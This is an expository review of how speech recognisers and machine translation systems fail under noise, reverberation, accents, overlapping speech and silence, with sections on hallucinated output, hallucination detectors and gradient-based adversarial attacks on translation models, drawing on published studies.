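Equipment causes other kinds of damage. Clipping, which happens when a sound exceeds the largest value the recorder can store, flattens the peaks of the waveform and adds frequencies that the speaker never produced. A traditional telephone line cuts off everything above about 3,400 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. Heavy audio compression also discards fine detail. A lost network packet leaves a gap in the recording, and the recogniser can only predict the missing speech from context.

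### Error rates as the noise gets louder

In 2022, Radford and colleagues added white noise or recordings of pub chatter to audiobook clips and compared Whisper with 14 models trained wholly or partly on audiobooks. When the noise was faint, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, many of those models beat Whisper. When pub noise brought the ratio below 10 dB, all 14 did worse than Whisper.

In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems on NOIZEUS, a set of short sentences mixed with noise from places such as streets, restaurants and railway stations. The table gives the WER in per cent.

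| System | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 24.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 34.7 |
| Parakeet v3 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 14.7 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 2.6 | 6.2 | 20.6 | 62.4 |

Errors increase faster as the noise approaches the level of the speech. Every system's WER more than doubled between 5 and 0 dB. Results in mild noise are also a poor predictor of results in loud noise. GPT-4o-transcribe was slightly ahead of Parakeet at 15 dB but far behind it at 0 dB.

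Recordings with the same SNR can differ greatly in difficulty. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports Nvidia's own test of Parakeet on audiobook clips with added music and noise. The model's WER was 1.9% on nearly clean audio, 2.2% at 10 dB, 4.8% at 0 dB and 12.2% at −5 dB. At 0 dB, its WER on NOIZEUS was about eight times as high as on Nvidia's clips. The two tests use different sentences and different noise, so the comparison does not show which matters more.

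*Oído* (2026), which describes small recognisers that run on a five-dollar chip, keeps the sentences the same and changes only the noise. At 5 dB, car noise added less than 0.3 percentage points to the WER. Car noise is mostly a low rumble, below the frequencies that distinguish one word from another. Kitchen and living-room noise added roughly 1 to 2 points, and cafeteria noise, which contains other people's speech, added 4.7 to 6.0.

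Everyday noise can be severe enough to make speech recognition much less accurate. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports earlier results on two hours of recordings of young children's surroundings. The average word error rate was 17% where the signal-to-noise ratio was between 12 and 24 dB, and 62% where it was between −9 and −4 dB. But such noise is rare in many speech collections. On the recordings used to develop *Omnilingual ASR*, error rates rose in the noisiest clips and were nearly flat across the rest. Languages with little training audio were no more sensitive to noise than the others, although their error rates could be higher overall.

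General-purpose speech language models can fail much more severely than dedicated recognisers. In an outdoor scene from *RSA-Bench* (2026), the WER of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 1.7% in the first of five settings to 81% in the last. The WER of SALMONN, an older model, rose from 10% to 509%, mostly because it added words.

### Rooms, distance and other voices

Adding room reverberation to clean speech does little harm to good recognisers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) simulated a room where sound takes a full second to fade by 60 dB. Qwen3-ASR's WER rose from 4.7% to 5.0%, and Whisper large-v3's rose from 7.8% to 8.4%.

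Speech recorded in real rooms is harder to recognise. Xie and colleagues also used VOiCES, a collection of speech played through a loudspeaker in real rooms and recorded by distant microphones. Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 2.5% in the first room and 19.2% in the third, and Whisper large-v3 had 2.9% and 25.7%. A distant microphone picks up weaker speech along with the echo, so background noise has a larger effect. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), a recogniser's WER on simulated reverberant speech rose from 8.0% to 31.0% when white noise at 10 to 15 dB was added. The experiment didn't test noise without echo, so part of the increase may be unrelated to the echo.

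Meetings add interruptions and casual speech. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper's large version on the same meetings recorded by headset microphones and by a single distant microphone. Its WER was 2.7% on audiobooks, 16.9% on the headset recordings and 36.4% on the distant ones. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the speech itself, and distance roughly doubles the errors.

Shah and colleagues found the same weak point with Speech Robust Bench. On its normalised scale, where lower is better, Whisper's large version scored 3.1 for environmental noise and 40.9 for meetings and dinner parties recorded at a distance, but it was still the most robust of the English models on average. Nvidia's Canary led a public accuracy ranking at the time, in which Whisper was tenth, but came fifth for robustness because it was unusually sensitive to echo, room acoustics and changes of speed or pitch.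 Someone choosing between the two by average accuracy could therefore have picked the less robust one.

Speech recognisers still make many errors when two people talk at once. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers for banking assistants on British speech. The word error rate was 6.0% on clean audio, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with overlapping speech. It reached 28.6% when several disturbances were combined.

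When people talk over each other, speech recognizers often drop words without any sign that they are missing. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a system that left out nearly 40% of the words in overlapping stretches of English meetings. It recovered only about 18% of the words of whichever speaker it picked up second. Combining its output with a second model's cut the WER on overlapping speech from 53% to 38%, but the developers did not deploy the combination, partly because overlap made up only about 3% of their meeting audio. With so little overlap, the average WER for a whole meeting barely reflects the problem, even though the missing words may include an objection that changed a decision. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) found that a speech language model often kept the dominant voice and dropped the others, especially short responses such as "yes"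 or "right". The most accurate system in that comparison used several microphones to separate the voices before transcribing each one.

Missing audio also limits how accurate any recogniser can be. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each clip in scattered pieces, Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 34% and Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 37%. Real connections usually cause fewer errors. On the recordings with transmission dropouts that Xie and colleagues collected, the same two models had WERs of 4.2% and 7.0%.

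### Why varied training data helps

A network trained only on quiet audiobooks can treat any energy in a frequency band as part of a word, because in its training data it nearly always was. If the training recordings include traffic, music and cheap microphones, this rule stops working, and training favours patterns that survive these disturbances. The newer version of Canary made slightly fewer errors at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB than on almost noiseless speech (2.0% against 2.2%), probably because so much of its training audio contained some noise.

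*Whisper-AT* (2023) found that Whisper's internal vectors contain enough detail about background sounds to identify many of them. Its explanation is that Whisper recognises speech in light of the noise around it, rather than filtering the noise out early. If the vectors show that a dog is barking, for example, later layers can discount the energy that barking adds. This works less well when the noise occupies the same frequencies as the speech.

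Adding training data reduces errors most when there is little of it. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on random samples of their collection and measured the average WER on 12 English test sets. The average fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio to 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. Using all 681,070 hours lowered it only to 9.9%.

Shah and colleagues compared many models and found that the number of training hours had only a minor influence on robustness. This is compatible with Radford and colleagues' result, because more hours of the same kind of recording don't prepare a model for new conditions. Radford and colleagues' samples all came from the same varied collection, while some of the models in Speech Robust Bench were trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and still did badly in rooms and meetings.

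Larger models were generally more robust too. The multilingual Whisper models were all trained on the same data, but in Olivier and Raj's white-noise test the smallest had a WER of 93.2%, nearly three times that of the largest. Small networks apparently lack the capacity to use all the variety in their training data.

### Human listeners in the same noise

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared recognisers with native British listeners on sentences spoken with and without face masks. Some recordings had steady noise with the same average spectrum as speech, and others had pub noise. The listeners did better than every system except the large version of Whisper, which beat them in all conditions but pub noise, where the two did equally well.

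According to a summary by the University of Zurich, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, while Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence with wrong words in the gaps. A reader can see that a fragment is incomplete but may not notice the wrong words in a complete sentence, so the two transcripts can have equal error rates without being equally safe to use.

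The result also depends on the language and the room. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognisers as audiologists test people, by finding the SNR at which they recognise half the words. On unpredictable English sentences, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. In German, it needed an SNR 4.9 dB higher. In reverberant rooms, it needed an SNR at least 5.9 dB higher than human listeners did, or speech almost four times as powerful relative to the noise. People can use their two ears to tell where sounds come from and separate a voice from noise elsewhere in the room, while Whisper receives a single channel.

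*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) compared Whisper with 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing, 10 blind listeners and 10 with hearing loss on Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At −5 dB, the sighted listeners got 75% of words right and Whisper 70%, a difference too small for the study to establish. Blind listeners got 90% right and those with hearing loss 45%. The study also tested −10 dB, but its average error rates there are higher than its figures for either of the two sentence types, so those averages can't be right as printed. Participants could replay each sentence as often as they liked, unlike people in a real conversation.

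These studies support the claim that a large recogniser can match people on English sentences in noise when it gets one clean channel and no echo. They don't establish that it can follow a conversation across a crowded room as well as a person can.

### Accents and dialects

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, and a dialect also has its own words and grammar. Neither damages the signal, but both cause errors because the model was trained on too few similar recordings, as with unfamiliar noise.

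The effect is hard to measure because groups of speakers in a test set often say different things. Ginjala and colleagues therefore used Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same prompts. They also tested accents on Common Voice, where volunteers read a wider range of sentences. The table gives WER in per cent for five of their nine models.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
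|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 28.7 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Whisper small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| Granite 8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine models, and the difference from White speakers was statistically clear for every model except Whisper large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues had asked whether decoders built on LLMs, which learn mostly from standard written English, would widen such gaps. Granite and Qwen3-ASR both have decoders of this kind, and the answer depends on the measure used. Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER of any model for Black speakers, but that was three times its WER for White speakers. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, had the smallest ratio because its WER was high for every group, so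 a Black user would still be better off with Qwen3-ASR.

On Indian accents, Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate than the medium version (19.0% against 13.2%), although it is twice the size. About half of large-v3's errors were inserted words, many of them in repeated phrases.

When speakers read the same prompts, their vocabulary is the same, but their ages, microphones and rooms can still differ. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the large share of Black and Native American speakers in the English group, but that can't be the whole explanation, since White speakers also had a high rate. Age may contribute. Whisper's WER was 11.4% for people aged 46 to 65 and 5.0% for those aged 18 to 22, though Qwen3-ASR did best on the older group. These systems do serve some groups worse than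 others, but accent doesn't explain all of the differences.

Noise can widen a gap in error rates between accents that looks small on clean speech. At 10 dB, Qwen3-ASR's WER for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while for Canadian accents it fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. The model's predictions are less certain for unfamiliar pronunciations, so less noise is needed to cause an error. In the harshest conditions, the ratio between groups' error rates usually shrank, but only because all the rates were high.

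### Whispers and young children

Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal cords, which produces much of the energy of normal speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems that all had a WER of 2.5% or less on normal speech. When people whispered, four left out 26 to 32% of the words, while most of the others left out 3% or less.

Some recognition errors arise before the audio reaches the recogniser. Many products use a voice activity detector, which passes on only the sound it classifies as speech. With a detector that discarded whispers, one system based on the Whisper model had a word error rate of 42.9% on whispered speech, compared with 1.0% on normal speech. Nearly all the errors were missing words, and retraining the recogniser would not fix them because it never received the discarded audio.

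Results on children's speech depend heavily on age. In one study described in the survey of early-childhood recordings, Whisper's WER in preschool classrooms was 15.0% for children and 14.7% for adults. With toddlers recorded at home, another system made 60 errors for every 100 speech sounds. Toddlers pronounce many words differently from adults and from each other, so training on adult speech offers little help.

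### From a misheard word to a wrong translation

Many systems translate speech by passing a recogniser's transcript to a text translator, so recognition errors can carry over into the translation. In an example from Ginjala and colleagues, a speaker with an Indian accent says "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 writes "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A good German translation of that transcript would be "Vielleicht sollten wir einfach schauen, was passiert", but the speaker's sentence should have become "Vielleicht solltest du einfach Urzeitkrebse züchten". Even a correct translation of the transcript would lose almost all of the original meaning. The change from "you" to "we" alone alters two German words, because the verb must agree with the pronoun.

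A speech recogniser normally writes real words in a plausible order, so the translator cannot spot its errors from the transcript as it could a misspelling such as "recieve". An automatic quality score that compares the translation with the transcript will not reflect these errors either.

Recognition and translation errors compound. If a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, and errors are independent, a ten-word sentence has a 60% chance of a perfect transcript. If the translator then translates 90% of perfect transcripts correctly, only 54% of sentences are free of errors at both stages. At a WER of 20%, the figure is below 10%. Real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so more sentences are error-free than this calculation suggests, and some recognition errors don't affect the meaning.

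Direct speech translation produces a translation without first making a transcript. Whisper can translate speech into English this way, with its decoder generating the translation from the encoder's vectors. If the audio leaves two words almost equally likely, a system that transcribes and then translates passes on only one of them, while a direct system can still use the evidence for both when it generates the translation. Neither system can recover a word that noise has completely covered.

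Radford and colleagues showed that direct translation can work well. On recordings in 21 languages, Whisper scored 29.1 BLEU without training on that collection, compared with 25.2 for the best earlier model. It gained most on languages with little data and was slightly behind on those with the most. However, the comparison included no chained systems or added noise, so it does not show that direct translation avoids compounded errors.

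Direct systems also need recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer than translated text. Whisper's training data included 125,000 hours of these recordings, gathered automatically. Of these, 9,000 hours were labelled as Welsh speech with English translations, but most were English speech that a language detector had misidentified as Welsh, paired with English captions. Whisper scored only 13 BLEU on Welsh, so in this case a recognition error harmed translation by corrupting the training data.

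## Output that has no basis in the input

Speech recognition and translation systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence that corresponds to nothing in the input. Researchers call this *hallucination*. It is rare in clear speech and in translation between widely spoken languages, but common when a recording contains no speech or when a language has little training text.

### What counts as a hallucination

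*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) defines a hallucination as a translation detached from its source. The paper classes a wrong name or date as an ordinary error, though it can be just as serious, because it is still an attempt to translate part of the source. Missing content is also treated separately.

The table compares failures on two inputs: a German sentence saying that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, and a recording of someone saying "pick the bread and peanut butter". The hallucinations are real outputs, and the second comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The other rows are illustrations.

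| Failure | Translation | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | Bus and subway tickets are too cheap, especially in Stockholm. | take the bread and peanut butter |
| Omission | Tickets are too expensive. | pick the bread |
| Repetition loop | Tickets for buses and buses and buses and buses | pick the bread and the bread and the bread |
| Hallucination | The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. | Take the bread and add butter. In a large mixing bowl, combine … |

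The hotel sentence keeps one word of its source, but some hallucinations keep nothing, such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" as the translation of a German sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view. Translation researchers usually count repetition loops as hallucinations too, although a loop can follow a correct transcript and leave its meaning intact. Some definitions for LLMs are wider still. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), for example, includes refusals and answers in the wrong language. Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from different papers are often not comparable.

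### Why a decoder continues without evidence

When the input x provides little information about the next token, a decoder's prediction P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) is close to P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the prediction of an ordinary language model. The decoder then continues with whatever text usually comes next, and each invented word makes further text on the same subject more likely. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) describes this as a common partial explanation for hallucination and bases a test on it, comparing two language models, one with access to the source and one without. If the model without the source predicts a word better, the source probably doesn't support that word.

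ALTI+ is a method that estimates how much the source and the earlier output each contribute to a prediction. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used it and found that a model made little use of the source during hallucinations, but these were induced by adding an unknown-word token to the output. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested naturally occurring hallucinations. A low source contribution distinguished translations completely detached from the source from all others almost perfectly. Among partial hallucinations, some scored like complete hallucinations and others like ordinary errors. The explanation that the model neglects the source therefore fits complete hallucinations better than partial ones.

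Lack of evidence in the input can't be the only cause of hallucinations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took translations that a detector had flagged and generated ten alternatives for each, randomly switching off parts of the network. This replaced most of the hallucinations with correct translations, so the model could use the source. They attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation.

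*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple linear rule applied to the vectors from Whisper's encoder can help predict hallucinations. The decoder can therefore produce likely text even when the encoder's output contains information that helps predict a hallucination. Adjusting those vectors cut the large model's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%.

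### One inserted word

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues showed that small changes to a sentence can make a translation model hallucinate. They took German sentences that a recurrent model translated acceptably into English, inserted one token into each, and translated them again. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one. Later papers cite this study under the name of another author, Katherine Lee.

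*Hallucination*, an online summary of the study, reports that the researchers could make the model hallucinate on 73% of sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A small Transformer hallucinated on about 15%. The researchers tried about 300 common, rare and mid-frequency tokens, as well as punctuation, at four positions in the sentence. The percentages are therefore closer to worst-case failure rates than to the chance that one random error causes a hallucination.

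Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that models are most fragile on sentences they have memorised. They trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and calculated for each pair

memorisation = average score with the pair in training − average score without it

where the score measures how closely the output matches the reference translation. A high value means that a model translates the sentence well only if it was trained on that very pair. Raunak and colleagues then inserted each of 30 common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others chosen at random. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the others.

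The size of the difference depends on the score. Those figures use chrF, but with BLEU they were 42 and 2, and with exact matches only 8 and 4. The most memorised sentences are also odd, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Unusual wording might cause both the memorisation and the fragility, so the experiment doesn't prove that one leads to the other.

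A second experiment gives stronger evidence that training data can cause hallucinations, because the researchers changed the data themselves. They added 21,000 pairs of German and English sentences that were not translations of each other. In one version, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times, each time paired with a different German sentence. The resulting model hallucinated on 9 of 21 new German sentences, and 8 of its outputs were exact copies of English training sentences. In another version, 21 German sentences were each paired with 1,000 unrelated English sentences, and the model produced repetition loops for 16 of them. A model trained without the added pairs did not hallucinate or produce loops. The effects were weaker for translation from English to German, with 2 hallucinations and 10 loops.

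### Large multilingual models

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, 2023) tested whether small changes still caused hallucinations in larger systems. They translated English into 31 languages after adding misspellings, capitalisation errors or a common token at the start. For languages with little training data, average hallucination rates ranged from 0.06% for ChatGPT to 0.30% for the largest M2M model. For languages with the most data, only one of the five models hallucinated at all. The difference from the 73% reported in 2018 partly reflects better models, but the earlier study also tried far more insertions.

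Models hallucinated more often on unaltered text. The next table gives average hallucination rates on Wikipedia sentences in 64 translation directions to and from English, grouped by how much training data the other language has. SMaLL100 is a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M model.

| Model | Parameters | Little data | Moderate data | Much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
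| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

A few languages account for much of the first column, since the median rates for the three M2M models were only 1.4 to 2.9%. Hallucinations were also more common when translating out of English than into it (4.1% against 2.3% for the medium model). More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and exact copies of some toxic outputs appeared in the web text used to build the training data.

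SMaLL100's decoder has three layers, compared with twelve in the M2M models. Its low hallucination rate fits the idea that a powerful decoder can generate text without relying on the source, and its translations did draw more on the source. But its developers also gave every language pair equal weight in training, so the smaller decoder may not be the reason for the low rate. Fewer hallucinations also did not necessarily mean better translations.

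ChatGPT failed in other ways, sometimes answering in the wrong language, adding text or explaining that it could not translate the sentence. Sampling again usually produced a proper translation. More recent translation LLMs seem to hallucinate very rarely on ordinary text. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that collecting enough examples of hallucination for training required translating a huge amount of text.

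### Invented sentences in transcripts

Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in spring 2023. The clips came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the correct transcript, then checked those clips by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total.

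Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% included false claims of authority, such as a made-up web address. When one speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller" to the transcript.

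Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses are part of the reason, because they leave the decoder with only background noise. On average, clips from speakers with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for other speakers. But within each group, clips with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than clips without them (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without).

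A statistical model that controlled for age, education and other factors linked both silence and longer utterances to hallucination. By its estimates, the difference in silence between the two groups raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%. Pauses therefore seem to be a modest part of the explanation.

The 1.4% is probably too low, because the method missed any hallucination that appeared identically in both runs. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated it, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none on the same clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had selected clips on which Whisper failed, so the test could not reveal clips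 on which the other services might fail.

### Silence, noise and newer models

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any text is a hallucination. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of them, often subtitle phrases or repeated acknowledgements. Aparin and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for the same model on other recordings. The rate depends on the length of the clip, among other things.

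Newer recognisers have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of files containing only noise, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system, designed to produce nothing when the signal is uncertain, produced text for 4.5%. The researchers assembled the test files themselves, so the comparison may favour their system.

General-purpose models that accept audio vary widely in whether they report speech that isn't there. On two silent clips in *MECAT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni correctly reported no speech, while the smallest Qwen2.5-Omni reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), however, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned "She asked if I had seen the movie" for a clip without intelligible speech, and GPT-4o's audio version produced a sentence about university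 tuition. The models were asked what the speaker says, which implies that someone is speaking. These are single examples from older models, so they show that the failure occurs, but not how often or whether the best systems of late 2026 share it.

In the same example, two other models produced "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!". Whisper produces similar phrases. A decoder would be expected to write them if its training data included many captioned videos that end with music or silence.

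Hallucinations can also spread when developers train one model on another's output. Raunak and colleagues used an automatic rule to count suspected hallucinations in their original training data and found 41. When a model trained on that data retranslated the same source sentences, the count rose to 120. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns of this risk for speech, since Distil-Whisper and other recognisers learned from Whisper's transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

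### Why fluent errors are harder to notice

A reader who has only the output can judge it only by how it reads. Most people who see "orchestra violence" in a transcript will guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". An invented sentence contains no such clue, and in Koenecke and colleagues' clips, invented sentences often followed accurately transcribed speech, which makes them more believable.

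Peters and Martins found that NLLB and GPT-3.5 still produced fluent English from misspelled French. They measured fluency by *perplexity* under GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity is low when each word is a likely continuation of the words before it. However, NLLB would lose about 21 points with every word altered, according to its COMET-slope. Fluent output under noise is not necessarily hallucinated, since much of the meaning may survive, but readers can no longer judge how much from the fluency.

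GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* describes an extreme case in which a system translating from a language with little training data invented a sentence that would have passed for a nearly flawless translation. A web search for the sentence found nothing, so the system probably did not simply copy it from a web page.

*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most text that Whisper invents during speech. That is plausible for "Thank you for watching" in a medical interview, but an invented relative or illness would fit the context, so a reviewer would have to listen to the recording to find it.

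### How averages hide rare failures

Suppose a test contains 1,000 clips of 15 words each, and a recogniser adds 15 invented words to 14 of them. The 210 extra words raise the WER by only 1.4 percentage points, much less than leaving capitals and punctuation in the text would. WER can't be computed in the usual way for a recording without speech, because the reference has no words and the formula would divide by zero.

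Rare severe errors also have little effect on COMET averages. If one translation in 1,000 falls from 88 points to 30, the average drops by less than 0.06. In Raunak and colleagues' experiment, the model that looped on 16 of 21 sentences still scored 34.0 BLEU on the ordinary test set, slightly above the 33.7 of the model trained without mismatched pairs. Finding such failures requires counting severe errors alongside the average and using a test set that includes the conditions that provoke them.

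### Detecting invented output

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins compared hallucination detectors on about 1.3 million German–English translations. They collected 3,415 that at least one detector flagged as suspicious and had professional translators label them. Of these, 60% were correct and only about 9% were hallucinations.

The best method that needed no reference translation was also one of the simplest. It averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to its own L output tokens:

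(1/L) · Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

A low value means that the model was unsure. Methods designed specifically to detect hallucinations often did worse. A rule that looks for repeated four-word sequences produced no false positives but found only 32 of 86 repetition loops. Another method looked for attention concentrated on the marker that ends the source sentence, but the translations it flagged were mostly correct.

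Dale and colleagues tested more methods on the same translations. The table shows what percentage of flagged translations were hallucinations when each method was set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Method | All hallucinations | Completely detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| Logical entailment in both directions (XNLI) | 24.1 | 60.4 |
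| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 25.9 | 70.3 |

COMET-QE, an earlier reference-free version of COMET, was nearly useless for detecting completely detached translations, probably because such metrics learn from data with few very bad translations. LaBSE, which compares the meanings of sentences across languages, did best, but about three quarters of its alarms in the first column were false. If translations were flagged at random, about 9% of the alarms would be correct, so the first three methods barely improved on chance at this setting. Precision could be very different in ordinary use, where hallucinations are much rarer but most correct translations are easier to recognise. The test also covers only one small model and one language pair.

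The choice of detector depends on access to the model. ALTI+ needs the model's internal values, so Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues could not apply it to ChatGPT. LaBSE and XNLI need only the source and the translation, so they work with closed commercial systems in the languages they cover.

Running a speech recogniser twice and comparing the transcripts can expose text that changes between runs, but it misses invented text that is the same in both. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* compiles a list of the phrases Whisper most often invents, so that software can search for them in transcripts. This method misses inventions that aren't on the list, and the speaker may have actually said a matched phrase such as "thank you".

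## Computed attacks on translation systems

Agarwal and colleagues found tokens that made a translation model hallucinate by trying about 300 of them in each sentence. An attacker who has the model's parameters can instead use gradients to rank the whole vocabulary, and can aim for a particular mistranslation. In 2017, a mistranslation led to a wrongful arrest when Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" as "attack them". The system had confused two words that differ by one letter, according to *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018). That error was an accident, but an attacker can search for similar ones. It is difficult to cause them without changing the meaning of the source sentence, and many published attacks fail to do so.

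### Ranking substitutions with one gradient

An attacker can rank every possible substitution with a single gradient computation, as Michel and colleagues do. The estimated change in loss is (w′ − wᵢ) · ∇ᵢL, where wᵢ is the original word's vector, w′ is the replacement's and ∇ᵢL is the gradient at that position. For example, if wᵢ is (1, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), a replacement at (2, 0) differs from wᵢ by (1, −1) and should raise the loss by 2 + 1 = 3. A replacement at (1, 3) differs by (0, 2) and should lower the loss by 2.

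The estimate is only rough. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one letter in every word of their German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, which is good enough to shortlist candidates but not to pick the best one reliably. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, therefore ran the model on the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position and kept the one with the best true loss. They report that checking at least ten tokens per position was critical to a strong attack.

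Allowing several substitutions makes the search much larger. A ten-word sentence has 120 sets of three positions, and with a vocabulary of 40,000 words each set allows 6.4 × 10¹³ combinations. Adding up three separate estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the first substitution changes the gradient at the other positions. A greedy search makes the best single change, recomputes the gradient and repeats, but it can miss pairs of changes that work only together. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several partly altered sentences at each step.

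These methods raise the model's loss, which is only an indirect measure of translation quality. Some attacks target the translation score more directly. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes earlier attacks that use a differentiable approximation of BLEU or a neural network that estimates the edit distance between sentences. Zou, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which can learn from the score without differentiating it, in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

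### Changing single letters

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that build word vectors from letters and were trained to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Such a model represents each letter as a list of zeros with a 1 in that letter's place. Replacing "a" with "b" moves the 1 from the first place to the second, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient for "b" minus the gradient for "a". The attack could also insert, delete or swap letters. It was not allowed to turn one known word into another, because the correct translation could change too. If it changed "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), a model that answered "nude" would be correct.

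When the attack changed every word, using gradients to choose the changes made little difference. Replacing one letter per word cut the German BLEU score to 4.5 with gradient-based choices and 6.9 with random ones. Swapping neighbouring letters cut it to 4.9 with gradient-based choices and 4.7 with random ones. Errors in every word ruin the translation however the attacker chooses them, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks on such brittle systems need a more specific goal.

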